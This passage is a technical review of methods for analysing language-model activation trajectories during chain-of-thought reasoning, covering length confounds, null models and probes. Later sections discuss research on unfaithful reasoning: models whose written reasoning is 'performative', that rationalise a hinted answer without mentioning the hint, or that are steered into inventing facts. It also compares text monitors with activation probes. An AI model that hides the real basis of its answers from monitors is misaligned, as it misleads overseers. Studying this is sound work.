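Activations also vary with a token's position, whatever the text is about. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measure this by splitting each activation into four parts:

activation = overall mean + position part + text part + remainder

For example, the position part for token 50 is the average activation at token 50 over many texts, minus the overall mean. The text part is the average activation over all the tokens of one text, minus the overall mean.

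The position parts form a smooth curve, often a spiral, that spans only about 8 to 13 dimensions in the models tested. Song and Zhong explain this shape by proving that if neighbouring positions have similar vectors, a few slow cosine waves describe the curve well. The smooth structure remained when they ran the model BLOOM on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, which have no argument or story to follow.

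The size of the effect differs greatly between models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the position part had a relative size of 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2, about 0.30 in BLOOM and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2. An arch in a GPT-2 plot may therefore mostly reflect position, but this is less likely in Llama 2. These figures are averages over layers, so the effect at a particular layer may be larger or smaller.

With enough texts, researchers can subtract the average activation at each position before running PCA. In GPT-2, the position and text parts are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.04 to 0.05, so removing the position directions removes little information about the topic. In Llama 2, the cosine is 0.19 to 0.32, so the two parts separate less cleanly.

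The subtraction can also remove effects of the reasoning. If most chains of thought start by restating the problem and end by checking the answer, the averages at early and late positions include the effects of those activities. One way to separate the effects of reasoning from those of position is to put unrelated text of varying length before the same problem. Effects of position should then change with the number of added tokens, while effects of the reasoning should stay with the same words.

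A component that reflects the stage of the work, and not just the token count, may still be unrelated to success. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) examines COCONUT and CODI, two methods in which a model reasons in a short series of internal vectors instead of words. In COCONUT, the second principal component separated the first two of the six steps from the last two, but correct and incorrect runs overlapped on the PCA plot. The component tracked progress through the steps, much like the story progress that Bigelow and colleagues found alongside emotion.

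### Vectors in a narrow cone

Activations can also crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated tokens have vectors that point in similar directions, which is called anisotropy. Song and Zhong note that anisotropy tends to appear in the last few layers, where the structure they describe, especially the position part, may collapse into fewer dimensions. This matters most for the studies that record only the final layer.

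Suppose every activation is the sum of one common vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, with all these vectors perpendicular to one another. Any two activations then have a cosine similarity of 0.9, even though their individual parts have a cosine similarity of 0. In that case, a cosine similarity of 0.9 between successive tokens would be no evidence that the model's state had barely changed.

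Centred PCA subtracts the common vector. Without centring, as in the plots by Ning and colleagues, the first component lies almost exactly along that vector and accounts for about 90% of the sum of squares. The common vector doesn't affect path length, directness or the angles between steps, because these depend on differences between activations, where it cancels out.

Researchers can test for a cone by computing the average cosine between the activations of tokens taken at random from different texts. If this average is well above zero, they should subtract the overall mean before comparing directions. The activations may still vary more in some directions than in others, so any simulated data used for comparison should have the same unequal spread.

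### Do activations behave like a random walk?

Defenders of trajectory analysis reply that there is no reason to expect a random walk across tokens, because a transformer's activations are running sums only across layers. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* reports that successive steps are almost unrelated in direction, and takes this as a sign that the model computes each activation anew. But independent random steps are also unrelated in direction, so that measurement can't rule out a random walk.

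Anderson's average cosine of about −0.4 is closer to the −0.5 expected from unrelated points than to the zero expected from a random walk, but it doesn't settle which description is right either. The same value could arise if each activation were the sum of a slow random walk and noise that is independent at every token. If the walk's squared step is half the noise variance, successive steps have an average cosine of −0.4. Yet over 1,000 tokens, the walk contributes about 83 times as much variance as the noise, so PCA would show the usual arch even though the individual steps look like jumps between unrelated points.

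Distances over longer gaps would distinguish these cases. Unrelated points are equally far apart on average at every gap, while in a random walk the squared distance keeps growing with the gap. If something pulls the states back towards a centre, the squared distance grows at first and then levels off. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed this last case, in which each step also moves the state back by a fraction α of its distance from the centre. Over 1,000 steps, α = 0.0001 gave almost the same curves as a random walk with no pull, α = 0.001 visibly distorted them and α = 0.1 made them unrecognisable. Even a weak pull can therefore remove the arch if the trajectory is long enough. But if the pull is weaker in some directions, those directions come to dominate the components, and the path along them can still look like a random walk.

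Jaca and colleagues conclude that their trajectories are not simple random walks among the model's stored token embeddings. They estimated the trajectories' correlation dimension, which describes how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance, and found that it differed from that of the embeddings. This does not rule out a random walk through states outside the vocabulary.

In Carson and Reisizadeh's data, the first 40 components account for about half of the variance, whereas a single random walk has 61% in its first component. But they pooled thousands of chains that averaged only four moves each. Many independent random walks would also spread their variance over many components, because each would drift in a different direction. The result is evidence against one set of axes shared by all chains, but it can't show whether each chain resembles a random walk.

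A better comparison uses simulated data that match the real trajectory in everything except the feature of interest. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) does this for vectors trained to store text in compressed form, which are not activations recorded during generation. The study keeps the length of every step in a trajectory, but shuffles the order of the lengths and sends each step in a random direction. It then counts how many components the real and simulated paths need to explain 99% of the variance. For smaller models, the real paths needed 0.82 to 0.89 times as many components as the simulated ones, so a random walk would produce most of the apparent simplicity. The remaining difference is evidence of some order in the steps.

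This comparison would be less suitable for activations that jump around a fixed centre from token to token. A simulated path made of independent steps of the same lengths would drift far away while the real one stayed nearby, so the two would differ greatly even if the real points were unrelated to one another. A fair null model must also reproduce how strongly states are related at each gap between tokens.

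Neuroscientists have faced the same difficulty. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* points out that shuffling time points preserves the number of dimensions in a recording but destroys its smoothness, while shuffling experimental conditions preserves the smoothness but not the number of dimensions. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* uses a method by Elsayed and Cunningham that generates artificial recordings with the same averages and correlations across time, neurons and conditions as the real data. A rotation in the real data is of interest only if it is stronger than the rotations in these artificial recordings.

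A smooth arch can also coincide with a real change. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) plotted how the outputs of small transformers changed during training. Some of the paths bent towards a general solution before turning towards one that relied on memorised tasks. Both solutions were marked on the plot, but neither was used to fit its two components. The bend also matched a separate measurement, in which the models' errors on unfamiliar tasks fell and then rose again. The two components explained only 27.5% of the variance, but this independent agreement is better evidence of a real change than a high percentage would have been.

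Another good test is to make predictions on new data from a path's shape and compare them with predictions from something simpler. Hadid and colleagues used magnetic brain recordings to predict which of three kinds of face a person was viewing, and tested each classifier on people it had not been trained on. Chance accuracy was 33.3%. The raw sensor values reached 41.7% and their principal components 41.8%, while measures of the path's shape, such as speed and turning angle, reached 38.8%. The shape contained some information, but less than the plain values the researchers computed it from.

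### Controls for a plot

Suppose a plot of a chain of thought forms an arch that turns just as the model starts to check its answer. In a random walk, the turn comes at the midpoint of whatever stretch the researcher analyses, so a quick first test is to change the endpoints and see whether the turn moves. The table lists this and other controls.

| Control | Result that would count against the interpretation |
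|---|---|
| Cut off the last third of the chain and fit PCA again | The turn moves to the new midpoint |
| Fit the components on other chains and project this one | The arch disappears |
| Subtract the average activation at each position | The arch disappears, although checking starts at different positions in different chains |
| Leave out the tokens or coordinates with very large values | The first component changes completely |
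| Simulate paths with the same spread and the same similarity at each gap | The simulated paths form equally clear arches |
| Mark where checking begins in many chains, without looking at the plots | The turns do not line up with the marks |

No single row is decisive. For instance, an arch can disappear when a chain is projected onto components computed from other chains because each problem uses its own directions, and a turn that tracks the midpoint may hide a smaller change at the start of checking. The last control is the most informative because PCA has no access to the marks and the chains differ in length.

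Researchers who publish a plot should also state which texts and tokens they used to fit the components, whether they centred or rescaled the activations, and how much variance each component explains. If they compare how direct trajectories are, they also need to correct for length. A shape that passes all these tests is still only a pattern in the activations. To find out whether the model uses that pattern, researchers need to change the activations along it.

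## Whether trajectory shape reflects reasoning or the length of the output

Several studies report that trajectories have different shapes on hard and easy problems, or in right and wrong answers. These differences might reflect how a model reasons, or only how long its output is. Length alone changes many measures of shape, and models write more on harder problems and often give longer answers when they are wrong.

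### How length changes directness

Suppose every step of a path has length 1, so a path of n steps has length n. In a high-dimensional random walk, the end is about √n from the start, so directness (the distance from start to end divided by path length) is about 1/√n. If the states are unrelated points, any two of them are about equally far apart, so the first and last are about 1 apart and directness is about 1/n.

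| Recorded steps | Straight line | Random walk | Unrelated points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.0006 |

A model's trajectories might have a directness of 0.10 on easy problems and 0.05 on hard ones. Random walks would show the same difference if the hard outputs were four times as long. Length here is counted in recorded steps, so a 4,000-token output has 400 steps if the researcher keeps every tenth token.

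### Six pairs of models

Gjølbye and colleagues designed their study to deal with this problem. They took 500 problems each from programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, which involves deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They compared each of six reasoning models with an ordinary chat model of the same family and size, using the same chat model for two of them.

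To measure difficulty, they recorded how often 32 models solved each problem over repeated runs and fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b, and assumes that

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

A model whose ability equals the problem's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is higher by 1 succeeds 73% of the time. The difficulty estimates agreed moderately with existing measures, such as Codeforces ratings for the programming problems (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.56).

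For each model and layer, they averaged directness over five runs per problem and fitted

directness = a + b₁ log(number of tokens) + remainder

The remainder is positive when the path is more direct than expected for its length. They then calculated the rank correlation between the remainder and difficulty.

Before the correction, the median correlation between directness and difficulty for reasoning models on programming problems was −0.73, so harder problems tended to have less direct paths. After the correction, it was +0.41. The table gives the corrected medians.

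| Domain | Reasoning models | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The sign can reverse because one correlation uses raw directness and the other accounts for path length. Suppose an easy problem gives a path of 100 steps with a directness of 0.10, and a hard one gives a path of 400 steps with a directness of 0.06. The hard problem's path is less direct, but if a typical 400-step path has a directness of 0.05, it is more direct than is typical for its length.

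Gjølbye and colleagues describe a reversal in all three domains. In mathematics, though, the correction mostly removes the correlation, and the baselines' median is still negative. The satisfiability result is positive in both groups, so it can't be specific to reasoning training. Reasoning models clearly differ from baselines only in programming.

### How well the correction works

The separation in programming appeared at all five recorded layers and remained with a different endpoint for the reasoning. But the result depends on the formula used to correct for length.

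Even for random walks, the relationship between directness and log length isn't exactly a straight line. If we fit a line to the random-walk values in the first table, the directness of the 400-step walk is 0.008 below the line, and that of the 100-step and 1,600-step walks is 0.004 above it. If most outputs were between 400 and 1,600 steps long, the longer ones would seem unusually direct for their length, even if every path were a random walk.

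Gjølbye and colleagues therefore tried three other corrections. One used 1/√N, the right formula for a random walk of N tokens, and its results closely matched the original ones (rank correlation +0.96). Another used the logarithms of both directness and length, which would fit either a random walk or unrelated points. Its results were uncorrelated with the original ones (−0.003). The last compared only problems with outputs of similar length, and its results were negatively correlated with the original ones (−0.62). They report that some gap between reasoning models and baselines remained under every correction, but its size varied.

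They consider a second measure, the unevenness of the path's curvature, more reliable. With the main correction, reasoning models' paths bent more evenly on harder programming problems, with a median correlation of about −0.5. But the correlation shrank to −0.02 when they compared outputs of similar length. This comparison assumes the least about how length affects shape, so the near-zero result is a serious weakness.

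Averaging over runs may cause another error. A random walk of 100 steps has a directness of 0.10 and one of 900 steps has 0.033, for an average of 0.067. But a walk of 500 steps, their average length, has a directness of 0.045. If output length varies more between runs on harder problems, the trajectories for those problems will seem too direct for their average length. Fitting the correction to individual runs would avoid this.

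### Other explanations for the difference

Even a perfect correction for length would leave the result hard to interpret, because difficulty affects length. If an easy and a hard problem have equally long outputs, the easy problem's output is unusually long. The model may have kept rechecking a finished answer or gone in circles, which would make the path less direct. The positive correlation could then come from these less direct paths on easy problems, with no change in how the model works on hard ones.

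The two groups also differed in programming ability. The baselines solved 52 to 183 of the 500 problems at least once, while the reasoning models solved 257 to 362. If most problems are far beyond a model, differences in difficulty may hardly affect its behaviour. In mathematics and satisfiability, the two groups were much closer in estimated ability, and their corrected correlations were closer too.

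Gjølbye and colleagues repeated the programming analysis separately for correct and incorrect runs. For the reasoning models, the effect was much weaker in incorrect runs (median +0.10) than in correct ones (median +0.40).

Behaviours that anyone can find by reading the output may explain some of the pattern. Three small language models labelled each sentence for behaviours such as changing strategy or expressing doubt. In the four models trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, each of these two behaviours accounted statistically for at least 71% of the link between difficulty and corrected directness. That link was much weaker in the other two reasoning models. These figures don't show that the behaviours shape the path.

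An experiment on one reasoning model also failed to identify a cause. The researchers found the direction in the activations that best predicted difficulty and added it at different strengths while the model reasoned. The corrected correlation did not change consistently, and random directions had similar effects. The test was limited, because adding the same vector at every token moves the whole path at that layer without changing its shape, unless the text also changes.

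### Effective dimension and difficulty

Another measure of shape is effective dimension, the number of principal components needed to explain a chosen share of the variance, such as 95%. Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, propose using it to measure task difficulty. They chose 43 of the easiest and 43 of the hardest questions from the mathematics benchmark MATH500 and ran each three times on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average effective dimension was 155 for easy questions and 285 for hard ones.

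They measured how well this separates the two groups with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hard question scores higher than a randomly chosen easy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROCs were 0.90, 0.94 and 0.96, from the smallest model to the largest.

Length could produce much of this difference. After centring, n points span at most n − 1 dimensions. If the points are unrelated and the space has many more dimensions than points, reaching 95% of the variance takes about 95% of those n − 1 dimensions, so doubling the length nearly doubles the effective dimension. A long random walk, by contrast, needs only about 12 components at any length. We might expect the rise from 155 to 285 if hard answers were nearly twice as long and the states were mostly independent of one another.

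Masoomi and colleagues did not compare effective dimension with token count as a predictor of difficulty. When they excluded answers that reached the 1,200-token limit, the gap in the largest model fell only from 129 components to 119, but the remaining answers could still differ greatly in length. The measure also worked on the first 20% of each answer, but that portion contains more tokens when the answer is longer.

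Gjølbye and colleagues tested a similar measure, the number of components that explain 90% of the variance. Correcting for length reduced its median correlation with difficulty in reasoning models from +0.65 to +0.18 on programming problems and from +0.58 to zero on satisfiability problems. Although the models and problems differ, this suggests that most of the link between effective dimension and difficulty comes from length.

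### Scale and domain

Anderson compared Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters by effective dimension, the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance. For legal reasoning, it fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. For science it barely changed, from 237 to 235, and for mathematics it was 501 in both. Anderson concludes that larger models "crystallise" legal reasoning into a simpler form, while scientific and mathematical reasoning stays "liquid".

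The measure does not adjust for the number of tokens, so the number of components could fall only because the larger model gave shorter legal answers. The value 501 is also suspicious because it appears three times, for law in the smaller model and for mathematics in both models. The analysis may have capped the value, for example by limiting the number of points. If so, it could have missed a real change in mathematics. The models also come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so they differ in more than size.

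Anderson reports a second change in the paths for legal answers, one that depends less on length. He compared each path's start-to-end direction with the average direction, and the mean cosine similarity rose from 0.72 to 0.94 in the larger model. But these are final-layer activations, which depend heavily on the next token, so the larger model may simply end its legal answers more uniformly.

### Correct and incorrect runs

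Output length can also confound comparisons between correct and incorrect runs. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, report that correct runs make more "progress" and have less curvature than incorrect ones. They define progress as the distance from start to end divided by the number of tokens, so in a random walk it falls as the output gets longer. If incorrect runs are longer, they could score lower on progress for that reason.

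A separate analysis by Jiang and colleagues is more informative. They found that the distance from start to end grew roughly as T^0.82 in correct runs and T^0.53 in incorrect ones, where T is the number of tokens. The second figure is close to the T^0.5 of a random walk. The greater length of incorrect runs can't alone explain this difference, because the exponents describe how distance grows with length. However, they measured distance along eight directions selected using known correct and incorrect runs. The selection favoured directions in which correct runs varied more from step to step, so it may have created part of the difference.

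These growth rates mean that the measure of progress falls by about 22% in correct runs and 48% in incorrect ones when an output becomes four times as long. Jiang and colleagues checked that their method worked equally well on problems needing few or many reasoning steps, but did not compare it with a prediction from token count.

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* does make this comparison. Its measure, StALT, is the average distance between successive tokens' activations, with most weight on the layers that change each token's vector the most. StALT doesn't automatically fall with length as directness does. It tended to be higher in correct runs, but those runs were also shorter. The table compares the AUROC for StALT with the AUROC for predicting that shorter outputs are correct, averaged over the models in each group.

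| Benchmark | Qwen3, three sizes: StALT | Qwen3: token count | Two other reasoning models: StALT | Others: token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro, science subjects | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

In the Qwen3 models, where the researchers first noticed the pattern, StALT predicted correctness about as well as token count or slightly better. In the other two models, it did worse than token count on every benchmark. StALT still predicted correctness among outputs of similar length, which suggests it contains some information beyond length, but that test covered only one model on MATH-500.

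The paper interprets StALT as a sign of internal reasoning, partly because StALT rose when Qwen3-4B switched to its "thinking" mode on mathematics problems. On GPQA-Diamond, however, thinking mode improved accuracy but lowered StALT. The paper suggests that recalling facts weakens the signal on GPQA-Diamond, but it did not test this explanation.

Masoomi and colleagues control length better when they predict correctness than when they predict difficulty. Using only the first 64 tokens of every answer, they reached an AUROC of 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84 for their three models, from smallest to largest. But they mixed very easy and very hard questions. Given the accuracies they report, a predictor that used only whether a question came from the easy or the hard group would reach 0.78, 0.84 and 0.80, which is better than their own predictor for the middle model. Much of their result could therefore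 come from recognising hard questions. Their predictor also uses the path's position, including its starting point, so it doesn't test shape alone.

### Reasoning energy

In *How Hard Does It Think?*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) take each step of a chain of thought and compute the similarity between every pair of its tokens at each layer. They define the step's "reasoning energy" as the total change in these similarities from layer to layer. They report that incorrect runs often had lower energy at certain stages, such as the final check.

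Energy may depend on the length of a step. It is always zero for a step with only two tokens, because two centred points are opposites and rescaling the pattern doesn't count as a change. Short steps could therefore have low energy however much work the model did on them.

To predict which answers were wrong, Wei and colleagues combined energy with token count and compared this combination with several simpler predictors, including token count alone. They scored each predictor by F1, which combines the share of wrong answers it caught with the share of answers it flagged that were actually wrong. Across three models and six benchmarks, token count alone matched or beat the combination in 6 of 18 comparisons. The combination led by more than 0.02 in only two, both with Gemma-3-4B on mathematics. A very high score can mean little when a model gets most answers wrong. The combination scored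 0.974 for Phi-4-mini on the MuSiQue benchmark, but this model got 95% of the answers wrong, so labelling every answer wrong would give the same score.

Wei and colleagues report that performance fell slightly when token count was left out, but the overall trends stayed the same. Energy may therefore contain some information about correctness, but in most of these tests it added little information beyond length.

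### Separating length from reasoning

A better experiment would vary length and difficulty independently. Researchers could use easy tasks that require long answers, such as a series of 50 simple sums, and hard puzzles with short solutions, then compare the same number of tokens from each output. If harder tasks still had more direct paths, length could not be the reason. If the paths differed only between long and short tasks, the supposed effect of difficulty would be an effect of length. All the models should also be able to do the tasks, so that researchers don't mistake a weak model's failures for a different style of reasoning.

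The best way to test whether trajectory shape reflects correctness is to compare right and wrong answers of matched length from the same model to the same problem. This keeps difficulty constant, so a classifier can't succeed by recognising hard problems. Researchers should also test whether shape and token count together predict correctness on new problems better than token count alone, and should fit any length correction to individual runs.

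Researchers could do some of this with existing data. Gjølbye and colleagues have published their trajectories, including 30 runs per programming problem for one reasoning model. On problems that this model sometimes solves, researchers could pair correct and incorrect runs of similar length and check whether the trajectories still differ in shape.

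## Whether the activations hold the answer before the text gives it

Most measures of a trajectory's shape predict correctness little better than a count of tokens. Researchers can instead look for specific content in the activations. If they can read a reasoning model's answer there long before it appears in the text, the activations show something that a reader of the text would miss.

### Three predictors of the final answer

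In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They cut each chain of thought at successive points and tried to predict which letter the model would eventually choose, whether or not that choice was correct.

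| Predictor | What it receives | How it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | The activations of all tokens so far, at one layer | Weights and combines them into a score for each letter |
| Forced answer | The text so far | The researchers end the reasoning early, start the answer and compare the model's probabilities for the four letters |
| Text monitor | The question, the options and the chain so far | Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, names a letter or replies "N/A" |

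A simple attention probe gives each token i a weight αᵢ proportional to exp(q·hᵢ), where hᵢ is the token's activation and the weights sum to one. The score for option c is Σ αᵢ(w_c·hᵢ). Training sets the vector q, which determines how much weight each token gets, and the vectors w_c, which determine how each activation contributes to each option's score. Boppana and colleagues trained one probe per layer on chains of random length from MMLU-Redux and tested it on 528 other questions. They also applied the same probes to GPQA-Diamond without further training.

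For R1 on MMLU-Redux, the best attention probe predicted the final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the chain. The best linear probe, which used one token at a time, reached 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The linear probe works at every token only if the answer always lies along the same directions. But a transformer can store an answer at a few tokens and read it later, as it does with sentiment at commas. If the answer is readable at only 10 of 1,000 tokens, a linear probe can succeed only at those 10, while an attention probe can draw on them from any later token.

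### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were already accurate at the start of the chain, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative" because the model writes as if it were still deciding. On GPQA-Diamond, all three predictors were much less accurate at the start and improved gradually.

To quantify this, they fitted a smooth curve to each predictor's accuracy over the chain and averaged the difference between the curves' slopes.

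| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These figures are differences in slope, so a probe that was always 20 percentage points more accurate than the monitor would score zero. The 0.012 for R1 means that the probe and the monitor improved at almost the same rate on hard questions. The contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose figure for hard questions is still about half its figure for easy ones.

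The probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux, and their average accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was lower, at 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. Poor transfer could explain part of the contrast between the two datasets, but forced answers, which need no training, show the same pattern.

Results from smaller models trained on R1's outputs support the link to difficulty. On MMLU-Redux, the probe's accuracy was 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model, accuracy started near chance and rose mainly in the second half of the chain. These results fit the explanation that the answer is present early if the model can recall it, and otherwise emerges as the model works.

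### The monitor's instructions

The prompt told the monitor not to solve the question, to use only evidence from the reasoning so far, and to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early. It also told the monitor not to count mere discussion of an option as a preference. The monitor therefore reported which answer the text had favoured up to that point.

This is a sensible way to find out whether a model's text discloses its answer, but it does not show that anyone needs the activations to predict that answer. Most capable models will choose the same option on a recall question, so a reader who answered the question could often predict R1's choice before seeing any of its reasoning. Goodfire's *reasoning theater*, a plain-language summary of the study, states that on easy questions the model "internally knows its final answer from the start". The forced answers support this in the sense that the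 model could already have given the answer, but the gap between probe and monitor doesn't show that the answer was hidden from a reader.

The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on labelled chains, while the monitor had only written instructions. In an Alignment Forum post, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues assembled nine tasks on which a prompted GPT-5.2 monitor falls short on unfamiliar data. Trained probes often did better than prompted monitors, but so did simple classifiers based on word frequencies, which do not use activations. Some of the probe's advantage in *Reasoning Theater* may therefore come from its training. A fairer test would train a text-only baseline on the same chains and labels.

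### Backtracking and stopping early

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". To see whether such phrases accompany real changes of mind, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step at which a model backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden insight. In 215 of R1's 522 chains on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These chains contained 2.0 marked steps per 100, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6.

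According to the abstract, these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The figures support a weaker claim, since the confident chains still had about half as many. Question difficulty could also explain the difference, because a model has high confidence and little to reconsider when a question is easy.

Timing within a chain is a better test, but the results were mixed. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a 20-point shift in the probe's confidence as in other stretches. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS showed yet another pattern. Changing the number of steps or the size of the shift also changed the results substantially. The probe and the text can still match well in individual chains. On a question about Python, for example, the probe first favoured the answer for Python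 2 and switched at about the point where the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3.

If a probe detects that the answer is already available, software can stop the chain of thought early and save computation. The headline figures are that this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. For R1, the results depend on the confidence threshold. Stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond saved 50%. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. These savings are useful regardless of what the probe detects.

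### When the forced answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence of a reasoning chain. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic and science problems. They left out chains for problems the model could solve without reasoning, so the answer had to emerge somewhere in the chain.

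Confidence in the answer usually rose abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b on the MATH-500 benchmark, the largest rise from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call this point the commitment boundary. On average, it came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma, depending on the benchmark, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Its position depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task, which is in some tension with the emphasis on difficulty in *Reasoning Theater*.

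They also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains on competition mathematics and forced a new answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged: numbers before the boundary altered | Answer unchanged: numbers after it altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven, because a model given an altered ending still had the intact first part to rely on. Even so, heavy alteration of the ending changed 28% of the answers, so the later text had some influence. Scalena and colleagues also point out that forcing an answer is itself an intervention. It shows what the model would answer if it had to stop, but the model might have changed its answer if it had continued.

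Forced answers don't always settle early. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen 2.5 models after each step of school mathematics problems and made them answer. They were right 1.5% of the time with the question alone and 2% after the first step. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), linear probes could read the carries of a calculation from the activations, but the model's answer when asked directly usually didn't become correct and stay correct until near the end of the chain. So a probe may find intermediate values before the model can give the answer.

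### Answers present before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer before the first word of reasoning. They gave five chat models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence contains an anachronism. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the activation at the final colon. Their probe was the difference between two averages:

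w = average activation before "yes" answers − average activation before "no" answers

They scored each new question by the cosine similarity between its activation and w. A single token was enough, probably because the token was always the same and "yes" meant the same thing throughout each task. By contrast, the linear probes in *Reasoning Theater* had to find an arbitrary letter at any point in a chain.

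The AUROC for telling "yes" from "no" answers was at least 0.98 for anachronisms and for judging whether social behaviour is acceptable. It was 0.81 to 0.96 for the plausibility of statements about sports and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Written reasoning helped most on logical deduction, where it raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%. As in *Reasoning Theater*, the early answer was clearest on the tasks that required the least reasoning.

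To test for a causal effect, Cox and colleagues added multiples of w to the models' activations at every generated token. This flipped more answers than adding random perpendicular vectors of the same length. The random vectors still flipped up to about half of the answers, as would be expected if a model were guessing between two options. The advantage of w was clearest in the two largest models.

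Some of the steered chains invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated correct facts and then drew the opposite conclusion. Cox and colleagues argue that the invented facts show the model could still reason, so the flipped answers didn't come from a general breakdown. Their own check weakens this argument, because the model that judged a random sample of 200 steered chains with wrong answers found that 108 contained both false statements and a conclusion that didn't follow.

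The steering also continued through the tokens of the final answer, so it may have changed the choice of answer directly, without altering an earlier belief. In GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model tested, the probes were weaker on three of the four tasks, and steering had a negligible effect compared with random vectors.

Cox and colleagues call these answers "pre-committed", but the probe had found the answer the model would give by default, and contrary text could often override it. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But on the anachronisms task, where the probes were almost perfect, 52% to 78% of answers changed when the researchers inserted reasoning that implied the wrong answer.

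*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger causal evidence from two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before the first reasoning token, linear probes predicted whether the model would call an external tool, such as a music player's volume control, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. Strong steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction, while steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. When steered towards a tool call, Qwen3-4B set the volume to 100 after being asked to play a song, and justified this in its reasoning.

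A probe's high accuracy before the reasoning starts may still come from the prompt, which lists the tools and often makes clear whether any of them fits. *Why2Speak* (2026) checked this for a different decision, whether a model intervenes or abstains. Activation probes outperformed a classifier based on the prompt's word frequencies only modestly before the reasoning, but substantially after it.

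### Reasoning towards a hint

A model can also adopt an answer because the prompt suggests it, and then write reasoning that never mentions the suggestion. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, call this motivated reasoning. They gave Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks, once without a hint and once with a hint towards each option. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag marking the option as correct. They labeled each hinted run by comparing its answer with the one the model gave without a hint.

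| Label | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | Another option | The hinted option |
| Aligned | The hinted option | The hinted option |
| Resistant | Another option | The same as without the hint |

Motivated and aligned runs end with the same answer, so a reader has to use the reasoning to tell them apart. For two of the three types of hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin removed reasoning chains that mentioned the hint. They then trained nonlinear probes on single activations and compared them with GPT-5-nano, which received the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer.

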